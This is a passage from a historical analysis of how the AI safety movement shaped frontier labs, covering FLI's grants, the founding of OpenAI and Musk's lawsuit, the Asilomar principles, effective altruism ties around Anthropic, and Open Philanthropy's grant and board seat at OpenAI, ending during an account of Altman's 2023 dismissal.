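The programme made AI safety more respectable among academics. Before 2015 most work on the control of advanced AI came from a few institutes outside computer science departments. Afterwards a professor could list a competitive grant for such work, alongside colleagues from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Dewey, who had moved to FLI to run the grants, told Vanian that AI needed both kinds of engineer found at a nuclear power station, those who make the reactor efficient and those who stop it from blowing up. In this comparison safety is an ordinary part of engineering, which is probably how most academics preferred to think of it.

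The change had limits. Applying for a grant did not show that a researcher shared Bostrom's concerns, since the money was itself a reason to apply and the topics were broad enough for someone who thought he was wrong to apply in good faith. FLI had also advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, which made the long application less worthwhile for large laboratories. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was part of the reason deep learning, the method behind nearly all later AI progress, was under-represented among the winners. Many of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had still never heard of AI alignment.

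Bostrom's institute wrote that this was the type of research it had been "pushing for so hard" and that it was grateful to have contributed. Its claim to have contributed is self-interested but reasonable, since a member of its staff helped draft the letter and its director wrote the book that many participants had read. Russell was at least as important, because he was senior enough, and had become concerned about the problem independently enough, that computer scientists could sign his letter without appearing to follow a philosopher.

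### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of the founders' private emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

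DeepMind's founders had used the same reasoning to justify building AI, but Altman cast Google, DeepMind's owner, as the careless rival. In the email, he gave no reason to think a new laboratory would be safer than Google's and did not address whether Google would speed up in response.

In June, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" for the planned laboratory. He proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. In November he planned to require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity. The launch statement of 11 December said that OpenAI would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free from the need to make money for investors. It warned that human-level AI could do great damage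 if people built or used it badly, but focused more on spreading the technology widely than on controlling it.

The same emails also show competition with Google and Facebook. Musk insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in commitments because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what those companies were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others did not provide. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. The founding researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000, although one had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000.

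Concern for humanity helped OpenAI recruit people to whom rivals could offer more money. Altman told Musk that the new staff were joking that DeepMind lacked "do the right thing" on its side. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a 2018 email that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". The concern may still have been sincere, as Brockman also argued in that email for more work on safety, since it would not matter who won if everyone died. But OpenAI had a practical reason to talk about safety in public whether or not it acted on it, so its public statements are weaker evidence of its motives than its private ones.

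Within a month of the launch, a critic whose name is redacted in the released email challenged the founders' ideas about openness by sending Musk an essay from *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular in the rationalist community. The essay argued that if AI suddenly became much more capable, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, published research would help whoever had the most computers and the fewest scruples. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, answered that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but should share everything for now, partly to attract staff. Musk replied only "Yup". *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reported that Musk testified at the 2026 trial that the "Open" in OpenAI stood for open source.

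Musk's rivalry with Google was hard to separate from his fear of AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he believed its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. On this view, beating DeepMind was a safety measure. But when the founders decided in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers, Musk asked for more than half of the shares and initial control. He said his control would soon shrink to about a quarter of the board's votes. Sutskever and Brockman objected in September that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship, and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AI was really his main motive. Musk broke off the talks the same day and left the board in February 2018.

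These emails are better evidence than later recollection because nobody wrote them for use in a trial, but the two sides and their lawyers chose much of what the public can read. According to *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024), OpenAI published its first batch in 2024 to show that Musk had backed a for-profit company and wanted it to raise "billions" to match Google. Counting how often the founders mention safety or Google would therefore establish little. It is more telling that the two concerns appear together in Altman's first proposal, two years before the quarrel over control.

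### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the mission he had funded. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, a small part of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of a conversation he had with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page had answered that it would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk testified that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit".

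Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013, but The New York Times put it in July 2015, which matters because that would be after Altman's proposal. Musk testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, but in the earliest email the parties have released, Altman suggests the project. Musk and Altman may have talked about it before then.

Musk had an interest in presenting himself as a betrayed donor, because by 2026 he owned a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had left because he could not have total control and was now trying to harm a competitor. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that Musk conceded the founders had discussed a for-profit arm early on, and that he would have accepted one if "the tail didn't wag the dog". When his lawyers wanted an expert to testify about extinction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the testimony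 and remarked that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite these risks.

The court did not decide who was right about OpenAI's purpose. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her saying she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Musk announced that he would appeal. As of August, according to Mondaq's Chinese legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, he had asked for an immediate final judgment on these claims but had not yet filed an appeal. His competition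 claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained open, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

### Did the conference lead to OpenAI?

FLI's conference could have influenced the founding of OpenAI, since Musk and Sutskever both attended and OpenAI launched eleven months later. But the beliefs behind OpenAI were older. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind, so he was trying to keep Google from controlling the technology at least a year before the conference.

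In their own statements, Musk and Altman point to influences other than the Puerto Rico conference. Musk credits his argument with Page. In his proposal, Altman mentions Google and the impossibility of stopping AI, but not Puerto Rico. In a 2023 post, he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind to raise money and also called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman took part in that decision, so his account is stronger evidence here than it was for DeepMind. But he was teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI should not exist, and he was referring to years of writing rather than to the conference.

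The financial sacrifices Musk and Sutskever made don't show that the Puerto Rico conference influenced them, because they could have made the same sacrifices without attending. Musk gave OpenAI nearly four times what he gave FLI, and Sutskever turned down a great deal of money from Google.

The strongest evidence against the claim that the conference led to OpenAI's founding comes from comparing who attended with what they did afterwards. Altman, who proposed the laboratory, did not attend. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman attended and went back to work at Google, and most of the other guests did not found any organisation. The conference may have helped Musk get to know Sutskever, whom he later worked hard to recruit. This could have mattered a good deal, since OpenAI needed a researcher of his standing, but a direct approach from Musk or Altman might have worked just as well.

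The conference therefore deserves much of the credit for the grants programme but little for OpenAI. There is much stronger evidence for the wider claim that OpenAI would not exist in the same form without the risk argument. Altman had discussed the argument with MIRI's director and recommended Bostrom's book only three months before he wrote to Musk, and his proposal begins with the question of whether to stop AI altogether, which few investors were asking in 2015. The result was not what most of the advocates wanted. Musk now says that he meant OpenAI to offset Google but that it accelerated the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

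### The Asilomar principles

FLI held a larger conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. Participants voted on a list of proposed principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported. Most concern general matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and human control. A few bear directly on frontier labs, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and another that planning against catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.

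More than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles, among them Hassabis, Sutskever and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and thought fears of extinction were exaggerated. Musk and Stephen Hawking also endorsed the principles. Because the signatories' views differed so much, the text could hardly require anything that one of them would have refused to do. It sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, and nobody checks whether developers comply.

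California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, but no frontier lab appears to have publicly cited them as its reason for launching, delaying or withholding a model. The nearest thing is OpenAI's charter of April 2018, in which the company promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project comes close to building AGI first. This resembles the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety, and several OpenAI employees had been at the conference. But the charter does not mention Asilomar, and the founders had feared a race since Altman's first email to Musk about Google.

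## Social ties, shared membership and recruitment

Holden Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, but he did not accept it until early 2015. In between, he learned things from friends that no published report on the subject would have told him. His change of mind mattered because he went on to run Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people, including him, great weight in making them.

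### How a sceptic came round

His fuller account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, begins with the people who told him about Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. They belonged to the circle that later became effective altruism. He enjoyed their company and their blogs, and he could follow the logic of the argument, but he felt unqualified to judge it. So he looked at who endorsed it, and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed that such an important subject must have experts, and that they had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. In a long 2012 critique of MIRI, he guessed that the main counterargument was that advanced AI might work as a tool, which gives people answers and leaves them to act, rather than as an agent that pursues goals by itself.

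Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in machine learning. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. This gave him a different explanation for the experts' silence. Researchers seldom put such things in print, but he could believe the explanation because he knew the people who told him.

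Public events then changed his views further. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and expected AI researchers to ignore or criticise it. The warm reception astonished him, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

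Karnofsky expected readers to suspect that he had simply absorbed his friends' opinions. He called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute and introduced him to some of the community's views, but Karnofsky said he had little social contact with its other members. The timing partly supports his account. He knew people in the community for eight years while rejecting its main claim about AI, so agreement on that claim was not what drew him to them, and knowing them was not enough to change his mind.

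But people are poor judges of how much their friends affect them. Karnofsky also counted what he heard from friends in machine learning as evidence about the field, although what he heard depended on which friends he had. He wrote that as his opinion of effective altruists improved, he became more inclined to believe they had thought their arguments through. His trust in the group had grown partly out of a shared interest in effective charity, and it made him more receptive to the group's case about AI.

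### The Amodeis, Karnofsky and Christiano

Dario Amodei also got to know Karnofsky through charity. In 2010, as a physics student at Princeton, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009*, explaining why he had given $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves the delivery of vaccines to children. He compared it with Stop TB, which gives governments money for tuberculosis treatment. He thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, which made Stop TB look like better value. He chose VillageReach anyway because he could check each step between his money and a vaccinated child. He had discussed the decision with GiveWell's staff, and Karnofsky and Toby Ord both commented on the post.

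GiveWell affected where this gift went, but Amodei had been giving to charities in poor countries since 2006, the year before GiveWell began. He found GiveWell through a link on an economics blog. The post does not mention AI. According to his sister Daniela, he became interested in AI at college, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He therefore had both interests before he had any known tie to Karnofsky, which points towards selection. His friends may still have affected how he connected effective giving with AI, and whether he came to see AI as a danger as well as an opportunity.

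By December 2012 the contact covered more than choosing charities. GiveWell (2012) published notes of a conversation with Amodei, the computer scientist Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and five others. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI, disclosed at the end that by March 2017 Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's housemates, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The same page listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage, because they would help the organisations communicate. They probably did, since housemates hear about plans and doubts long before anyone writes them down, but housemates also find it harder to judge each other's projects impartially.

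Open Philanthropy requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors wherever these might overlap with their grants, and to update these disclosures at least once a year. Its lawyers then list the conflicts that matter. The organisation published such disclosures until August 2017 but has since kept them internal by default, so outsiders know more about the friendships behind the OpenAI grant than about those behind most later grants.

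Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*. He joined her at Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its responsible scaling policy, the written rules that require stronger safeguards as model capabilities become more dangerous. The marriage is an obvious explanation for his choice of employer, but another lab might well have hired him too, since he had sat on OpenAI's board for four years and had given up running Open Philanthropy to concentrate on AI risk. He says he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, so outsiders have reason to discount his favourable judgements of Anthropic, even where he would have reached them anyway.

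Christiano's career links several formally separate organisations. In 2017 he and Amodei were among the researchers who published a method of training AI systems on people's preferences, which later helped make chatbots usable. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company but has powers over the choice of its directors. He and Amodei were also colleagues, which is enough to explain their joint research. Their shared house matters more for the later appointments, which depend on whom people trust.

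### Membership and denial

Effective altruism has no membership list, so outsiders have to rely on rough signs of who belongs. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as has Amanda Askell, the philosopher who shapes the character of Anthropic's AI system Claude. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign and Askell the 67th, so both joined when the pledge was little known. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that dozens of other employees, if not hundreds, have almost certainly signed the pledge too.

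The best comparison between companies comes from an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined, although those four together employ far more people. But the Anthropic registrants were a tiny fraction of the company's thousands of staff, and three were recruiters, who may have come to hire rather than because they belonged to the movement. The figures show that Anthropic is unusually close to effective altruism for an AI company, but not how many of its staff share the movement's views or whether those who do held them before they were hired.

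Anthropic's leaders describe their relationship with effective altruism as distant. In Levy's (2025) Wired profile, *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also says he is not part of it.

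Two days after the profile appeared, a pseudonymous member of the movement's main online forum replied with *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025). The post compared the two women's remarks with Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky. It also listed Dario Amodei's pledge, the shared house, the company's early investors and the trustees with jobs in the movement. burner2 accepted that the Amodeis could choose not to call themselves effective altruists, but called it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement. In the comments, someone quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, which said that both were excited about effective altruism. Several people thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone.

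The criticism is mostly right about the ties. Daniela Amodei is married to a co-founder of GiveWell and once praised effective altruism on her wedding page, so she knows the subject well, whatever she now calls herself. These ties are weaker evidence of what she believes, because people do leave movements and only she can say whether she identifies with this one. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion said the company was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, but far less close than the movement's own organisations, and that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists. Amodei later described her position more carefully, comparing it to overlapping with a political ideology without belonging to a party.

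Daniela and Dario Amodei had good reasons to keep their distance from effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged the movement's reputation since late 2022, and some in the technology industry blamed the movement for OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman a year later. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that by September 2026 allies of President Trump were trying to make Dario the face of AI "doomerism". The fraud could explain what Daniela told Wired, but that campaign cannot, because she spoke to the magazine eighteen months earlier.

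Who talks to whom matters more for influence than the label does. Karnofsky led the development of Anthropic's revised scaling policy of February 2026, which recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, Karnofsky noted that many of the company's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". A reviewer who owns no shares could still be assessing the work of friends, former colleagues or a possible future employer. Replacing individual reviewers would not help much if most qualified people came through the same network.

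### From career advice to a job at a lab

Organisations also help people without this kind of acquaintance enter the field. 80,000 Hours, which William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started in Oxford in 2011, advises people on how to do the most good through their work and now treats AI as its most important subject. It offers articles, a podcast, a job board and free calls with advisers. The advisers can also introduce newcomers to people in the field, which can save them months of writing to strangers.

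Research fellowships are often the next step. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, pays fellows to spend about three months on an AI safety project under an experienced researcher, and many of its mentors work at frontier labs. Employers cannot learn much from a CV about whether someone can do original research in a young field, so it helps them to hear from a mentor who has watched the person work for three months. Anthropic now runs its own fellowship, which lets it see candidates' work before hiring them.

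The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The spending produced a supply of people who took jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

It is hard to say how many of the trained researchers went to the labs. MATS has reported that roughly four in five of its earlier graduates now work on AI safety, but this figure combines frontier labs with non-profits, universities and government institutes, so it does not measure how many joined companies. It is also a poor measure of the programme's effect, because applicants already want to work in the field and MATS picks the ones most likely to succeed.

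### The argument over lab jobs

Effective altruists disagree sharply about whether to send people to the labs. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that a frontier company can reduce risk in ways an outside group cannot. It can develop cheap safety measures that competitors might copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced systems can do. He also thinks little would change if safety-minded people withdrew, because others would keep building AI at much the same pace.

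The effect of refusing a job at an AI company depends on who would take it instead. Suppose that Mei, a gifted engineer who worries about AI, turns down a job building new models. If an equally gifted engineer without those worries takes it, the company moves just as fast and has one fewer cautious employee. If the next candidate is much weaker, her refusal slows the company down. Karnofsky's argument therefore gets weaker the harder someone is to replace, and is weakest for the exceptional people the labs most want. It works better for jobs in safety research and security, where a more capable recruit mostly adds protection. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction. When forum members urged it in 2024 to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies, it kept those in safety and security.

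Safety research and work on more powerful AI can be hard to separate, as the early history of large language models shows. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Dario Amodei, then in charge of safety research at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so his team helped to build bigger models. He argued that OpenAI should enlarge them as fast as possible but hold back their release, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. GPT-3, which came out of this work in 2020, drew other companies' attention to the same method. Critics in the movement conclude that safety researchers removed obstacles that might have delayed the race by years. Hao's finding that no other company was then prepared to spend so much on the approach supports this view. Still, Google had invented the underlying design and had more computers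 than OpenAI, so the delay might have been short.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a critic of its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "a real risk" of many people in the AI safety movement "being too cozy with AI companies". He thought such people might hesitate to propose remedies that would hurt the companies badly. Even without bribery or bad faith, someone whose friends work at Anthropic, and who might want to work there later, will find it unpleasant to demand that the company close.

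Some recruits leave and use what they learned against their former employers. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, quit Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 100 million views, The Standard reported. Both men had more credibility with the public because they had worked at a lab. Their departures are evidence that the jobs did not silence them, but colleagues who softened their views and stayed would not attract the same attention.

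### Separating influence from selection

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning its shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) and the study of existential risk had merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The forums and career services bring in people who find the ideas convincing. Those people produce research and forecasts that take the ideas as a starting point, and this work attracts more recruits. Members also bring the ideas into the companies,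 universities and policy organisations they join.

Karnofsky's account fits this description in one respect. After changing his mind, he gave more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously, and Open Philanthropy began to fund the movement's growth. But the study interprets a culture and does not follow individuals over time or compare them with similar people outside the community, so it can explain how a shared view might sustain itself but not establish how many people the community converted. A community can also reinforce a belief that is true. Karnofsky's report of the experts' silence suggests that mainstream computer science had social pressures too, which discouraged people from looking at the risk.

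In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences to measure how often researchers in AI safety work with those in AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as bias. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two. A safety researcher will therefore mostly hear from other safety researchers. But this divide could be the result of selection, since people choose co-authors who share their interests.

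Experiments can get round this problem, at least for jobs. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar reported in Science in 2022 on tests in which LinkedIn had randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million users. Because the variation was random, differences in later job moves must have come from the new ties. Fairly weak ties, between people with few contacts in common, helped people change jobs more than close ties did. If the same holds in AI, someone a newcomer chats to at a conference may help their career more than an old friend would.

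Fellowships offer a similar opportunity because they turn away many applicants. Suppose a programme ranks its candidates, and a researcher follows the last hundred it accepted and the first hundred it rejected. The two groups should be almost equally able and worried about AI. Two years later, 45 of the accepted group and 30 of the rejected group work at frontier labs. The fellowship therefore put about 15 people into the labs, although a programme that counted only its own graduates would claim all 45. If candidates also recorded their views on AI risk when they applied, the same comparison would show whether the fellowship changed their beliefs too.

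No such comparison exists for the Amodeis, Christiano or Karnofsky. The best substitute is a dated record of someone's views before the contact became close. Karnofsky's critique of MIRI is one, and it makes his later change of mind unusually easy to see.

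## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million, paid as $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. This is the clearest case of a safety funder trying to use a grant to gain influence inside a frontier lab. Open Philanthropy stated in advance what it wanted from the grant and how it would judge the results, but it does not appear to have published an assessment, so outsiders have to judge the grant by what OpenAI did afterwards.

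### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI started the discussions by asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader offer, under which OpenAI could spend the money as it liked and the two organisations would become partners. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership.

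Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that employed top researchers, was advancing the field, and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It believed such companies could make safety research a respectable career and would help shape policy if the technology arrived soon. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was the obvious place for a donor to seek a board seat.

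The grant was about twice the total Open Philanthropy gave MIRI up to July 2022. Open Philanthropy expected the size to surprise people and explained that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than bet on one line of research.

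Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He planned to press for more alignment research, where there was promising work to do, and for close study of the policy problems that advanced AI would raise. He also planned to argue for high-quality basic research, a less obvious goal for a safety advocate because it can make AI more capable as well as safer. Open Philanthropy hoped to introduce OpenAI to groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute. The grant's published terms set no limits on what OpenAI built or released, so Karnofsky would have to rely on persuasion and his single vote on the board.

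When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, because OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view.

The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement look more troubling given who advised it. It wrote in the same announcement that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI at the time. The advice was good, since OpenAI did become a leader of the field, but Open Philanthropy was partly relying on OpenAI's own researchers to judge whether OpenAI was worth funding.

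### How much of OpenAI's money it was

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant equalled 3 per cent of the $1 billion in commitments announced at OpenAI's launch, but most of the $1 billion never arrived. In a reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The grant was therefore about 22 per cent of the roughly $135 million total, and about a third of what donors other than Musk gave. TechStory reports a similar total from tax filings, $133.2 million up to 2021.

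The money also came when OpenAI needed it. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries and operations. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's trial notes, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. If Open Philanthropy paid its $10 million on schedule that year, it supplied about a fifth of the total. OpenAI also gained another donor worried about AI risk, Jaan Tallinn, whom it welcomed in the same announcement that said Musk was leaving the board.

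### Karnofsky's four years on the board

Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agreed about risk. After three years, it would conduct a fuller review of whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing risk. OpenAI was clearly still a leading lab, but the other questions are harder to answer.

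OpenAI expanded its alignment research, as Karnofsky wanted, and Christiano led this work from 2017 to 2021. But he and Amodei worked at OpenAI before the grant, and OpenAI was looking for money for safety research when it approached Open Philanthropy, so the research would probably have gone ahead anyway. Karnofsky may have helped to protect its staff and budget. He did not manage to settle the safety team's dispute with OpenAI's management, and he was still a director with special responsibility for safety when Amodei and several colleagues left to start Anthropic around the end of 2020.

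OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, a year after Karnofsky joined the board, said OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less. Open Philanthropy held the same view, and the timing is consistent with Karnofsky having influenced the charter. But Sutskever had already argued for becoming less open in January 2016, and Open Philanthropy had noticed OpenAI moving in that direction before it made the grant. Karnofsky may have argued for the charter's promise to help a safety-conscious competitor, but any of his colleagues who feared a race may have done so too.

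Karnofsky had little influence on the decision to create a for-profit arm, because OpenAI's founders had settled on the idea in 2017. They created it in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and the non-profit has always controlled the for-profit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In principle, this made Karnofsky's seat more valuable, since the board now controlled a much richer company. But OpenAI no longer depended on donors. Fortune (2026) reports that the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and by TechStory's figures it received $3,066 in donations in 2021. When the grant ended in 2020, Open Philanthropy could not put much pressure on OpenAI by refusing to renew it.

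The fullest public description of what Karnofsky did on the board comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. In an online discussion among effective altruists, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure how much anyone could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to establish what difference a member of any board makes. He did not identify in these comments a decision that Karnofsky had changed.

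### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to start Anthropic, a competitor of which she was president. That September OpenAI appointed Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, to the board. She worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but the published terms of the grant did not give Open Philanthropy the right to choose his successor.

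Toner had a vote, but she had less access to the company than Karnofsky had. He had planned to be in the office every week, and two of his housemates and his future wife worked there. All three had left by the time Toner joined the board, and she was based in Washington. ChatGPT launched more than a year after she joined. In a video deposition played to jurors at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she said the board had learned of the launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal. If she is right, a director whom the safety community trusted did not know in advance about the release that set off the commercial race.

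Toner also testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test them for safety. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models. In notes on the deposition, The Verge's Elizabeth Lopatto wrote that Toner described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three outside directors left during 2023. Reid Hoffman left because his AI investments created a conflict of interest, Will Hurd left to run for president, and Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, also resigned. Six directors remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the three outside directors were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Toner. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the outside directors needed Sutskever's vote as well as all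 three of their own.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He used self-deleting emails to send Toner documents describing what he considered Altman's lies and toxic behaviour. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Keach Hagey's book, adds that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told the board that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction. The book also describes two discoveries directly related to safety: Altman had misrepresented which safety approvals some additions to GPT-4 had received, and he had not told the directors about a test of the model that Microsoft ran in India.

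McCauley testified that she worried Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also describes a dispute over a research paper in which Toner implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. After the paper appeared, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

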